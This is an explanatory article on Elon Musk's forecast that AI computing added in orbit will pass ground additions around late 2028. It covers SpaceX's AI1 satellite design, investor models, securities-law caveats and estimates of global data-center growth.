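# Musk's forecast that AI computing in orbit will overtake computing on Earth, and Google's cost objection

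## What an orbital data center is, and what SpaceX plans to build

At the end of October 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, predicted that from around the end of 2028, more AI computing power would be added in orbit each month than on Earth. He expected orbit to be far ahead in 2029, according to IT之家's *全球首富马斯克预言* (2026), a Chinese news report of his post on X. The same week, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said that a data center in orbit might be as much as 100 times more expensive than one on the ground.

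An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry AI chips, power them with sunlight and send the results to Earth. Nearly all AI today runs on terrestrial compute instead, meaning AI chips in data centers on the ground. ("Compute" is the industry's noun for computing capacity.)

### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

A data center on the ground is a large building full of computers, and its owner has to provide chips, electricity, cooling and a network. The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. They turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling system has to remove heat about as fast as the chips draw power. The network connects the chips to one another, so that many can work on one model, and to users. Builders buy the chips in racks, cabinets of processors that work together as one machine.

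The industry measures computing capacity by power because chip models change quickly and one can do several times the work of another, while builders have to secure electricity long in advance. A gigawatt of compute means AI chips that together draw one billion watts. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a reference design from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that fits about 40,000 Rubin-generation GPUs into a 100-megawatt site. At that ratio, a gigawatt is 400,000 GPUs, at 2.5 kilowatts each. All the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, which Heffernan converts to an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. That total includes a lot of non-AI computing.

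SpaceX uses its own narrower measure, nameplate compute, which is the number of installed processors times the power each one draws. It excludes cooling and other facility load, so a ground site that takes a gigawatt from the grid has somewhat less than a gigawatt of nameplate compute. Gigawatt figures from two companies may therefore not be comparable.

### The parts of the satellite

SpaceX calls its planned network of AI satellites Starmind, and the first model designed for it AI1. Brett Johnsen, the company's chief financial officer, described the design in an interview shortly before SpaceX went public (available in Chinese in 张, *IPO前夜，SpaceX CFO详解“五位一体超级闭环”*). His interviewer, the investor Gavin Baker, suggested calling it "a rack in space". Johnsen said AI1 is an enlarged Starlink V3, the newest satellite in SpaceX's internet network, with a computing module in place of the communications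 payload. It keeps Starlink's propulsion and links between satellites.

Solar panels make up most of an orbital data center's visible area. Quartz (2026) reports that the panels on the version SpaceX unveiled in June 2026 produce 150 kilowatts, at 250 watts per square meter. They therefore cover 600 square meters, somewhat more than a basketball court.

Nvidia is responsible for the computer. On December 1, 2026, it announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin rack that it designed with SpaceX for use in orbit. Kyber Galaxy links 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that direct the work, and takes up a third of the space of the rack on the ground, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026). It weighs roughly half a metric ton, according to Faisal's *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers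 in Orbit* (2026). Its design differs from the ground version's because nobody can visit it in orbit. It has no cables, its materials give off little gas in a vacuum, and it can recover when a cosmic ray disrupts a circuit.

A data center on Earth transfers its heat to air or water, but a satellite has neither around it, so it can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. AI1 would pump liquid between the computer and large fold-out radiators, which Baker described as stretching out behind the satellite, where they stay in shadow. SpaceX's web page for the project, *Starmind*, presents this as an advantage because, with no chillers, cooling towers or fans to run, cooling uses an order of magnitude less power. However, every extra kilowatt of computing requires more radiator area, which adds to what rockets must carry into orbit.

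Lasers would connect the AI satellites to one another and to Starlink, and data would reach the ground by antenna or laser, according to Notebookcheck. *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation* (David, 2026) describes radio as only a backup between satellites and for emergency commands. A question typed into a phone could go up to a Starlink satellite and then by laser to an AI1, where a model would produce an answer that returns the same way. This suits inference, the running of a finished model, because the question and answer are small compared with the computing needed. Nvidia's announcement of Kyber Galaxy mentions inference. Training a large model would be harder, because thousands of GPUs must exchange data constantly and each AI1 holds only one rack.

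### Constant sunlight, and the case for going to space

Tom's Hardware reports that AI1 would fly at roughly 600 kilometers in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes close to both poles on every lap and keeps a fixed angle to the Sun. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right tilt, the plane turns just under one degree a day, or once a year, which keeps pace with the Sun. Without the bulge, the plane would keep pointing the same way among the stars as the Earth traveled around the Sun, and an orbit in full sunlight in March would spend about a third of each lap in shadow by June. An operator can choose a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night, where the satellite is almost always lit. At 600 kilometers, the satellite still crosses the Earth's shadow for up to about twenty minutes of each 97-minute lap during a season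 around one solstice, so it needs batteries.

Johnsen says a solar panel in orbit collects about five times as much energy as one on the ground, or more. A rough calculation supports him. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, against about 1,000 on the ground under a clear noon sky. Over a year, a fixed panel in a sunny place on the ground produces as much energy as it would by running at full output for perhaps a quarter of the time. Multiplying the 1.36 ratio in sunlight strength by four to account for this gives about 5.4.

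Johnsen also argues that an orbital operator has no land to rent, no grid connection to wait for and no neighbors to object, and that its solar panels are cheaper because, without weather, they need no glass cover. He expects chips, the main expense in a satellite, to get cheaper with volume, while power, cooling and land on Earth get more expensive. In the same interview, he admitted that when he calls this a natural extension of Starlink, his engineers tell him to make clear how much work remains.

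The value of free sunlight depends on how much electricity adds to a data center's costs. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment group SoftBank, argues that electricity is a small part of operating costs and that the saving would not cover transport, maintenance and communication delays in space, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克预言AI算力将全部搬上太空* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field. SpaceX partly answers this by putting speed first on its page, which calls satellites "the fastest way to scale" when power on Earth is so hard to find. That argument can hold even if computing in orbit costs more, because a company with chips in a warehouse and no electricity for them might well pay extra to switch them on a year sooner, though hardly 100 times as much.

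### How a rocket company came to sell computing

SpaceX acquired its AI business in February 2026 by buying xAI, which Musk had founded and which makes the Grok chatbot. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and Musk's memo gave space data centers as the central reason for it, according to 凤凰网. The month before, SpaceX had asked the US communications regulator, the FCC, for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. It got its license on November 25, according to *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026). SpaceX went public in June, and orbital computing was part of its pitch to investors. It unveiled AI1 three days before the offering, and Tom's Hardware considers the timing deliberate.

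For now, SpaceX's AI computing business is on the ground. Its AI arm, SpaceXAI, rents computing to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Johnsen put the revenue at $3.75 billion a year, which he said made SpaceX the fifth-largest company in AI infrastructure. He described the ground sites as a way to prove the business model before orbital computing arrives at scale.

Google and Starcloud are also working on AI computing in orbit. Through Project Suncatcher, Google plans to run its own AI chips on satellites. The project's first test satellite launched on October 1, 2026, a month before Google's energy chief made her remark about cost. Starcloud, a start-up backed by Nvidia, put its first AI satellite into orbit in November 2025 and raised $250 million in August 2026.

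### AI1 in numbers

SpaceX gives AI1 a wingspan of 70 meters and a deployed height of 20 meters. The computing payload draws 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. SpaceX also lists a specific power of 70 kilowatts of computing per metric ton of satellite, a measure that largely determines how much computing fits on one rocket. SpaceX does not specify whether this figure is based on peak or average power, so the satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons if it is based on peak power and about 1.7 tons if it is based on the average.

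The design has grown since those June figures. At the unveiling, Musk compared AI1 to one rack of Nvidia's GB300 generation, which draws around 140 kilowatts on the ground, and SpaceX planned to keep the choice of chip open. In July he raised the peak power to about 250 kilowatts so that the satellite could carry a full Rubin rack, according to *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute*, on the blog of Basenor, a vendor. SpaceX chose Nvidia alone in August, and NVIDIA (2026) confirmed that the first satellite would be based on an adapted Rubin rack. The October figures come from Jin's (2026) *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, a Russian report of another post by Musk.

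| 2026 | Average compute | Peak compute | Solar array | Wingspan | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 120 kW | 150 kW | 150 kW | 70 m | Quartz |
| July | about 160 kW | about 250 kW, with batteries | not given | not given | Basenor |
| October | 160–210 kW | about 250 kW, with batteries | over 250 kW | over 75 m | Jin |
| November | 175 kW | up to 250 kW | not given | not given | Heffernan |

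Between June and October the solar array grew by two thirds, but the stated wingspan grew by only about 7%. Unless the true span is well over 75 meters, the panels must have become deeper or more efficient. The more important missing figure is the weight of the larger satellite, which Jin does not give. If SpaceX has kept the ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton, a 250-kilowatt AI1 would weigh about 3.6 tons. The half-ton computer would be about a seventh of that weight, and nearly all the rest would power it, cool it and connect it to Earth.

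Each satellite is a small data center. A gigawatt would take about 8,300 satellites at the June average of 120 kilowatts each, or about 5,700 at the November average of 175 kilowatts. The full million satellites would total 120 gigawatts at the June average, which is the figure in Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), or 175 gigawatts at the November average. Either total is more than twice the average draw of all data centers on Earth combined in 2025.

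No AI1 has flown as of early December 2026, and the planned date of the first launch has changed. Ehsan's *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (2026) notes that SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing put the first launch in 2028 at the earliest. In August Musk said it would come in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "considerable scale" to follow in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克加速太空数据中心布局* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Riley reported in late November that Musk said it could come as early as the third quarter of 2027, and Jin mentions prototypes early that year, with series production only toward its end. If the first AI1 flies in the third quarter of 2027, SpaceX would have fifteen to eighteen months to meet Musk's forecast of launching more computing each month than the whole world adds on the ground, or less than twelve if it flies on the date in the filing.

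## What Musk predicted, and what would make the prediction true

Musk made his forecast in a reply on X to Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who had posted a financial model of SpaceX. IT之家 had reported the reply by 15:37 Beijing time on October 31, 2026. That was 2:37 a.m. in Texas, so Musk wrote it late on October 30 or very early on October 31, US time. Other Chinese outlets followed on Monday, November 2, which may be why people often date the forecast to early November.

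The Chinese reports carry Musk's post in translation. *“太空AI时代”很快到来？马斯克重磅预测* (财联社, 2026) says roughly that the monthly deployment of orbital compute will probably pass ground compute around the end of 2028, and by a wide margin in 2029. Musk added that compute on the ground is trivial next to compute in orbit. The word translated here as "probably", 可能, can also mean "may", so it is hard to tell from the Chinese how confident he was. IT之家 omits the hedge and gives the date only as 2028.

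### The model he was answering

Maguire expected SpaceX's revenue to grow from $51.5 billion in 2026 to $274 billion in 2027 and $731 billion in 2028. SpaceX took in $18.7 billion in 2025, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, so he was forecasting a 39-fold increase in three years. He assumed SpaceX's computing capacity on the ground would rise from 1 gigawatt at the start of 2026 to 21 gigawatts at the end of 2028, and that each gigawatt would earn about $40 billion a year. At that rate, about 18 gigawatts would earn $731 billion a year. Ground computing could therefore account for nearly all of his 2028 figure, with little or nothing from orbit.

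The price is close to what one customer has agreed to pay. Space Insider reports that Google's contract with SpaceX is for $920 million a month, or $11 billion a year, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs on the ground. At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, that comes to $40 billion per gigawatt. But Google can cancel after December 2026, and it agreed to the price during a shortage. On November 8 Musk wrote that SpaceX's revenue "will drop" if compute becomes plentiful and cheap (Phillips, 2026, *Elon Musk Just Warned SpaceX Revenue 'Will Drop' If Compute Gets Cheap*). Maguire's model is therefore in tension with Musk's reply to it. If satellites were adding more computing each month than the whole world added on the ground, a gigawatt would probably not keep earning $40 billion a year. This problem would appear mostly from 2029 on, just after Maguire's figures end.

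In his model, Maguire expected SpaceX to earn $536 billion in 2028 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, but to spend $369 billion that year on buildings and equipment, so it would not have cash left over until the middle of the year. He warned that political obstacles and supply chains made these forecasts very uncertain. He also has a financial interest in the outcome, since Sequoia owns a large stake in SpaceX.

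Musk, whose stake is larger still, thought the figures might be too conservative. He also objected to an estimate by Kyle Reidhead, who runs the investment newsletter Milk Road, that SpaceX would spend $470 billion over five quarters and build up about $150 billion of debt. Musk replied that people were badly underestimating how efficiently SpaceX uses capital. His forecast about orbit came up in this argument over SpaceX's finances. Reports of the forecast include no number of gigawatts, satellites or launches, so anyone testing it has to supply those numbers.

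### Additions, and why they differ from the total

Musk's forecast is about the deployment rate, the amount of computing added per month, not the installed base, which is all the computing in place at a given date. 界面's *马斯克：预计2028年底太空AI算力新增规模将超过地面* (2026) explicitly compares new capacity in orbit with new capacity on the ground. 财联社 opens its report by saying that processing capacity in low orbit will far exceed ground capacity by 2029, which sounds like a claim about the total, and gives the monthly wording only afterward.

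An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the world has 100 gigawatts of AI computing on the ground at the end of 2028 and keeps adding 3 gigawatts a month. Orbit has 5 gigawatts and has just started adding 3 a month too. Its monthly additions then grow by a quarter of a gigawatt every month.

| Month | Added in orbit (GW) | Added on the ground (GW) | Total in orbit (GW) | Total on the ground (GW) | Orbit's share of total |
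|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 100 | 5% |
| March 2029 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 109 | 12% |
| June 2029 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 28.3 | 118 | 19% |
| December 2029 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 60.5 | 136 | 31% |
| April 2031 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 190.5 | 184 | 51% |

In this example, orbit adds more AI computing than the ground in every month of 2029, and twice as much by the end of the year, so Musk would have been right. But orbit would hold less than a third of the world's AI computing at the end of 2029, and would not hold half until April 2031.

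A satellite that replaces a dead one counts as a deployment but adds nothing to the installed base. Amazon has warned that SpaceX's full network would need 550 replacement satellites a day, Ehsan reports. For a million satellites, that implies a working life of about five years. Replacements would hardly matter in 2029, when every AI1 would be new, but a mature network could deploy many satellites each month without growing.

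Musk seems to expect that orbit will eventually have more total computing than Earth. In November he endorsed a podcast host's secondhand story that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had answered "five nines" when asked about computing in orbit, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026). Page apparently meant that 99.999% of computing would end up there, though the story gives no date.

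### Whose computing, and how to count it

Musk's prediction fits better as a claim about all computing on Earth than about SpaceX's alone, because the translated post refers to ground compute without naming an owner, and in February Musk had compared orbit with the total on Earth. But Maguire was modeling SpaceX's own ground capacity, so Musk could have meant only that SpaceX would soon add more in orbit than it adds on the ground. That would be much easier to achieve, since the world's additions include SpaceX's. Maguire's 20 extra gigawatts over three years average 0.56 gigawatts a month, and even SpaceX's hope of adding about 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026), is only 0.83 a month. SpaceX could also fulfill the narrower prediction by slowing its own construction on the ground.

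Musk usually measures computing in watts, but a comparison in watts depends on where one measures the power. In February he said that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need roughly a gigawatt of generating capacity on the ground, according to Slashdot's *Musk Predicts SpaceX Will Launch More AI Compute Per Year*. His gigawatt covers networking, storage, cooling on the hottest day of the year and spare generators. A rack of 72 such chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so the racks themselves would take only about 640 megawatts. Measuring ground sites at the power plant and satellites at the processor would therefore overstate computing on the ground by more than half. Counting each AI1 satellite at its peak of 250 kilowatts instead of its average of 175 would overstate orbit's total by 43%. The fairest measure is nameplate compute on both sides, with satellites counted at average power.

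Measuring computing in calculations per second would favor whichever side had newer chips. This should make little difference when comparing monthly additions, because builders in late 2028 would mostly be installing recent chips both in orbit and on the ground. It would matter more when comparing total installed computing, since data centers on the ground contain years of older hardware.

"Deployment" could also mean launch, arrival in the final orbit, or the start of useful work. After launch, a satellite has to reach its orbit, unfold its panels and radiators, and pass its tests, and some will fail along the way. Chips on the ground can also sit idle, in a finished building that has no electricity. Counting chips from the month they start work treats orbital and ground computing the same way.

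On these terms, the forecast comes true if, in some month around December 2028, the AI chips that start work in orbit draw more power than those that start work in all the world's ground data centers, and if orbit then pulls well ahead during 2029. To match each gigawatt added on the ground per month, SpaceX would need to put about 5,700 satellites of 175 kilowatts each into service every month, or 190 a day. By June 2026 it had launched just over 10,000 Starlink satellites in total, according to 张. It would have to exceed that number every two months to match just one gigawatt a month.

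Orbit could also take the lead if construction on the ground slowed. The obstacles Musk stresses most are electricity and permits, and he returned to them after the November elections. A chip shortage would not favor orbit in the same way, because both sides need chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects chip manufacturing to limit deployment on Earth and in space for the next few years. If it still does at the end of 2028, satellites and ground sites will be sharing one supply of chips, and Musk's forecast implies that more than half of the world's new AI computing, measured by power, will go into orbit.

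### His other dates in 2026

Musk made a related forecast in early February 2026, on a podcast with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. He expected space to become the most economical place for AI in "36 months but probably closer to 30 months", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk is getting serious about orbital data centers*. That would be between August 2028 and February 2029. According to Futurism's *Elon Musk’s Orbital Data Centers Are Staggeringly Huge*, he told SpaceX employees in the spring that computing would be cheaper in orbit within two to three years, which is about the same date.

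Those forecasts were about cost and the one in October was about quantity, but they give almost the same date. This is odd because a new technology normally becomes cheaper first and takes over later, once companies have had time to see the advantage, raise money and build factories. For both to happen around the end of 2028, SpaceX would have to build enormous numbers of satellites before anyone had shown that they were the cheaper option.

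The dates could also fit if computing on Earth could not keep expanding, because buyers would then go to orbit even at a higher price. In August Musk said that by about 2029 orbit might be the only way to keep expanding AI, because electricity and permits on the ground are limited (Jin, 2026, *Маск назвал 2029 год важнейшим для ИИ*). This is probably the best case for the October forecast, and it depends at least as much on what happens on Earth as on what SpaceX does.

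On the February podcast Musk also made a much bolder prediction, that in five years SpaceX would be launching more AI computing each year than the cumulative total on Earth, or at least a few hundred gigawatts a year. In the invented example above, orbit adds 55.5 gigawatts during 2029, and the ground has 136 by December. Orbit could therefore meet the October forecast comfortably while adding well under half of what the February one requires, although the February deadline is early 2031. SpaceX's stated goal is more modest. In June its finance chief, Johnsen, spoke of launching 100 gigawatts a year, or about 8 a month.

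Some of Musk's financial targets have moved closer this year. In August he expected SpaceX to reach a trillion dollars of revenue in 2030. On October 20 he told investors that annualized revenue would be between $500 billion and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Annualized revenue scales a short recent period up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than its actual revenue for the year. Even allowing for that, he had brought the top figure forward by three years in about two months.

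Few outsiders think orbital computing will grow as fast as Musk does. Fortune (2026) reported that Deutsche Bank's analysts see the obstacles as more a matter of engineering than physics, but another February article in Fortune (2026) reported that many experts think meaningful scale is decades away. Musk's forecast requires more than 50% of new capacity to go to space. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* calls it very unlikely, at first glance, that even 10% will go there in the next few years.

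In August, traders on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, gave a one-megawatt orbital data center a 15% chance of going live before January 2029 and a 39% chance before 2035, Webull reported. One megawatt, the average output of about six AI1 satellites, is far less than Musk predicted. The odds predate SpaceX's license from the FCC and Nvidia's announcement of Kyber Galaxy, and six separate satellites might not count as one data center under the terms of the bet. Still, a trader who believed Musk's schedule should have thought 15% was far too low.

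### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX was more cautious in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. In the S-1, filed on May 20, 2026, SpaceX said that orbital data centers relied on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist", Ehsan reports. A month earlier, the company's preliminary papers had raised doubts about whether the business would ever be commercially viable. According to Jin, SpaceX acknowledged in them that the project was technically very complex and that the whole strategy depended on Starship. Starship is SpaceX's large rocket, designed so that both stages can be reused.

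The S-1 gives 2028 as the earliest date, which Ehsan considers at least a year behind the schedule Musk gave in August, with a first launch in late 2027. That may overstate the gap, since the end of 2027 and the start of 2028 are only weeks apart, and a first launch is less than a deployment. In Johnsen's June version, SpaceX could demonstrate orbital computing in 2027 at the earliest, which is compatible with both schedules. The S-1 and Musk's October forecast differ more on scale. The S-1 says deployment might begin in 2028 at the earliest, whereas Musk forecast that computing in orbit would overtake computing in the rest of the world by the end of that year.

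The law explains much of the difference in tone. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a misleading statement or omission in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the executives who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they checked the contents with reasonable care. The company's lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of, because an extra warning costs nothing and may protect the company from an expensive lawsuit.

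A chief executive's posts are also subject to securities law, but investors who sue over a post generally have to prove that he lied or was reckless. Listed companies have further protection for forecasts. An honest but wildly optimistic prediction is usually protected if the company attaches proper warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection.

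Neither document is a neutral estimate. SpaceX would have warned that orbital computing might fail even if its executives were sure of success, so the general warnings are weak evidence of doubt inside the company. The statement about technologies that do not exist deserves more weight because it describes the state of the work in May 2026, rather than only what might go wrong later. Musk's post is biased toward optimism. He wrote it as head of a listed company, in a discussion of how much that company would earn, and he would lose little if he were wrong.

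### How his dates for Starship have held up

The AI satellites depend on Starship, and Musk has missed earlier target dates for that rocket. At a space congress in Adelaide in September 2017, he said he aimed to land at least two cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and to send people in 2024, though he called the first date aspirational. Both years passed without a flight to Mars. In September 2018 he introduced the Japanese businessman Yusaku Maezawa as the passenger for a trip around the Moon, planned for 2023. Maezawa canceled in June 2024 because he still had no firm date.

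Musk's best-documented missed target was for Starship. In September 2019 he said he wanted it to reach orbit in less than six months. The full rocket first flew in April 2023, 43 months later, and broke up after about four minutes. By November 2026 SpaceX was preparing for Flight 15, according to Phillips.

In all three cases Musk's date was much too early, which is a good reason to treat the end of 2028 as an early date rather than a central estimate. The record is less useful for judging whether computing in orbit will ever overtake computing on Earth. In October 2024, SpaceX caught a returning Starship booster in the arms of its launch tower on the first attempt, after the idea had sounded far-fetched for years. Stratechery's *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space* makes a similar point about Musk's car company, Tesla, whose share price made no sense until its Model 3 and Model Y succeeded.

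Musk's record also doesn't provide a reliable correction factor. His post came 26 months before the end of 2028. If the work took twice as long as he expects, orbit would take the lead early in 2031. If it took about seven times as long, as the 2019 promise did, the date would fall in the 2040s. The AI satellites could face a shorter delay than the early Starship did, because SpaceX already builds Starlink satellites in large numbers and the AI1 shares much of their design.

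A delay would damage this forecast more than it would damage a forecast of a Mars landing, because the amount of computing that orbit has to beat changes every month, while Mars will be no harder to reach in 2031 than in 2029. If companies keep building data centers on Earth at a faster and faster rate, each year of delay raises the number of satellites SpaceX needs. If they can't get enough electricity or permission to build, Musk could be right with a much smaller fleet.

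## How fast AI computing is being added on Earth

Depending on how one reads Musk's forecast, AI computing has to be added in orbit faster than either SpaceX or the whole world adds it on Earth. SpaceX reports its ground capacity every quarter. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the world, so the global rate has to be calculated from estimates of chip sales and spending.

### SpaceX's own sites

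SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate compute on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June and 1 gigawatt at the end of March. The September 2025 figure and the targets below come from Cape Fear Advisors, which notes that nameplate compute is not in the audited accounts.

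| Date | Nameplate compute (GW) | Added per month since the row above (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.6 | |
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| June 2026 | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| September 2026 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| December 2026 (target) | 2.5–3 | 0.27–0.43 |
| December 2027 (target) | 13 or more | at least 0.83 |

SpaceX would have to build more than eight times as fast throughout 2027 as it did in the third quarter to reach its target for the year. Musk set the target on the October 20 earnings call, where he said he was fairly confident of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 and would be surprised to end the year with less than 13, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. He also saw a small chance of passing 20. Eleven weeks earlier, he had expected a total closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its official report for the quarter, is more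 cautious. It lists matters on which investors should not place undue reliance, including the company's ability to expand nameplate compute and to obtain enough power and GPUs.

The target for the end of 2026 fits what Musk said about chips. He expected to switch on about 200,000 GB300 processors a month for the rest of the year. Allowing for slight differences between transcripts, Cape Fear Advisors converts this to 0.28 to 0.44 gigawatts a month, which would bring SpaceX to 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by December. Musk also spoke of keeping the same pace in 2027, mostly with Rubin chips, but that would not be enough to add 10 gigawatts in a year. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 200,000 Rubin GPUs a month come to 6 gigawatts a year, and 10 gigawatts would take about 333,000 a month.

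The best outside evidence for the target comes from satellite photographs and local filings. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, a SemiAnalysis report, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November and identified more than 9 gigawatts in all. They think 13 gigawatts is possible, though that would roughly equal everything Google has built since 1999. Their strongest point is how fast the buildings go up. One new building in Memphis took about five months, and they expect another, just over the state line in Mississippi, to take about four, so a site that SpaceX starts in the summer of 2027 could still count toward the total.

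Electricity is further behind than the buildings. Knuhtsen and colleagues found just over 8 gigawatts of power under Musk's control. By Musk's February rule of thumb, a gigawatt of generating capacity runs about 640 megawatts of racks, so 10 more gigawatts of nameplate compute would need around 16 gigawatts of generation. SpaceX could get by with fewer spare generators than that rule assumes, but the gap would still be large. Musk plans 20 gigawatts of new power and cooling in 2027. In August he said he did not expect to complete a similar plan. He wanted 20 gigawatts of projects so that, if a quarter of them ran late, he would still have about 15, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*.

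Cape Fear Advisors calculate that each gigawatt costs SpaceX at least $22.5 billion, which puts the 2027 target at $225 billion or more. SpaceX's total capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, before the October call, analysts expected total capital spending of $197.4 billion in 2028, less than the computing target alone would cost a year earlier. Johnsen said in August that new computing pays for itself in under a year. If so, the first sites could finance the later ones, but Bavto (2026) noted that he did not say whether his claim includes power, cooling and land or only the chips.

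Thirteen gigawatts by the end of 2027 therefore looks possible but optimistic. To add even half of the planned 10 gigawatts, SpaceX would have to build four times as fast as it did this summer.

### The rest of the world

Chip sales are the best starting point for a worldwide estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of electricity. It multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building, so the chips alone account for about 12 gigawatts. The Decoder's January article on the same sales database, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, gives a figure of just over 10 gigawatts, probably because it leaves out this overhead.

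According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI computing tripled during 2025, measured by computing capacity. Two thirds of the stock was therefore new that year, which is 20 of the 30 gigawatts, or slightly less because newer chips do more work per watt. By Musk's rule of thumb, 20 gigawatts at the power plant supports about 13 gigawatts of nameplate compute, so about 1.1 gigawatts were added each month.

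The largest cloud companies will invest about $716 billion in 2026, up from $437 billion in 2025, according to Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout*. A gigawatt of computing costs roughly $30 billion to $50 billion. The lower figure comes from a Goldman Sachs note on the cloud company CoreWeave, cited by Cape Fear Advisors, and the upper figure is the highest cost implied by SpaceX's fourth-quarter guidance. At those prices, $716 billion would buy 14 to 24 gigawatts, or 1.2 to 2.0 a month. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, but the total leaves out SpaceX and many smaller builders. Increasing the 2025 chip estimate in proportion to spending gives just under 1.8 gigawatts a month, which is within that range.

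The two biggest AI developers' plans are consistent with this. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.4, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that each will have 5 or 6 by the end of 2026. Together they would add about 0.4 gigawatts of nameplate compute a month, around a quarter of the world's additions. That share is plausible because they had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 and have been growing faster than the industry.

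Chips also take time to install, and Epoch AI assumes they come into use one or two quarters after the sale. In a market growing this quickly, that delay means the amount of computing that comes into use in a given month is a tenth to a fifth lower than the amount sold that month.

A forecast of electricity use gives a lower number. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is an increase of 515 terawatt-hours over five years, or 103 a year. Dividing 103 terawatt-hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 11.8 gigawatts of extra average load each year, or about 1 gigawatt a month. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase.

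The two methods measure different things. The IEA's figure measures electricity actually used, and chips do not run at full power all the time. It is also a net figure, so new machines that replace old ones hardly raise it. The IEA has also underestimated demand before. In early 2024 it forecast that AI data centers would use 90 terawatt-hours by 2026, which SemiAnalysis converted to about 10 gigawatts of computing equipment. By Epoch AI's figures, the world passed 10 gigawatts about a year early, even excluding chips not yet installed.

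### Why announcements run so far ahead

Companies announce much more capacity than they install. BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research service, found that developers had added 101 gigawatts to the announced pipeline of US data centers since December 2025, at least four times what the whole world is likely to install in 2026.

An announcement usually gives the final size of a campus that will take years to fill. Developers often apply to several utilities for one project because they do not know which will connect them first, and each application can look like a separate data center. Some developers have land but no customer or no chips. Even a serious builder announces more than it expects to finish, as Musk did when he listed 20 gigawatts of projects to get 15. Announcements may also count the power of the whole site.

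Sites due within a few months are much easier to predict. SemiAnalysis disputes a popular claim that half of the US data centers planned for 2026 are late. Over six months, its forecast of how much the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by about 1%, and its forecast for rented buildings changed by less than 5%. There is little sign that construction is failing now, though the pipeline is a poor guide to 2028.

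### Grid connections, turbines and transformers

On the October call Musk said that power, cooling and electrical equipment limit AI more than chips do. TBPN Digest (2026), summarizing an interview with SemiAnalysis, explains that connecting a gigawatt site to the grid is slow because the grid operator must first study whether the whole system can stay balanced with such a large new load. If the study shows that the lines are too weak, somebody has to build new ones before the site can open.

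New power stations are also scarce. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027, and more from 2028. Transformers, which change the voltage between the power line and the site, are another bottleneck. Manufacturers make the largest ones to order, and buyers commonly wait two years or longer.

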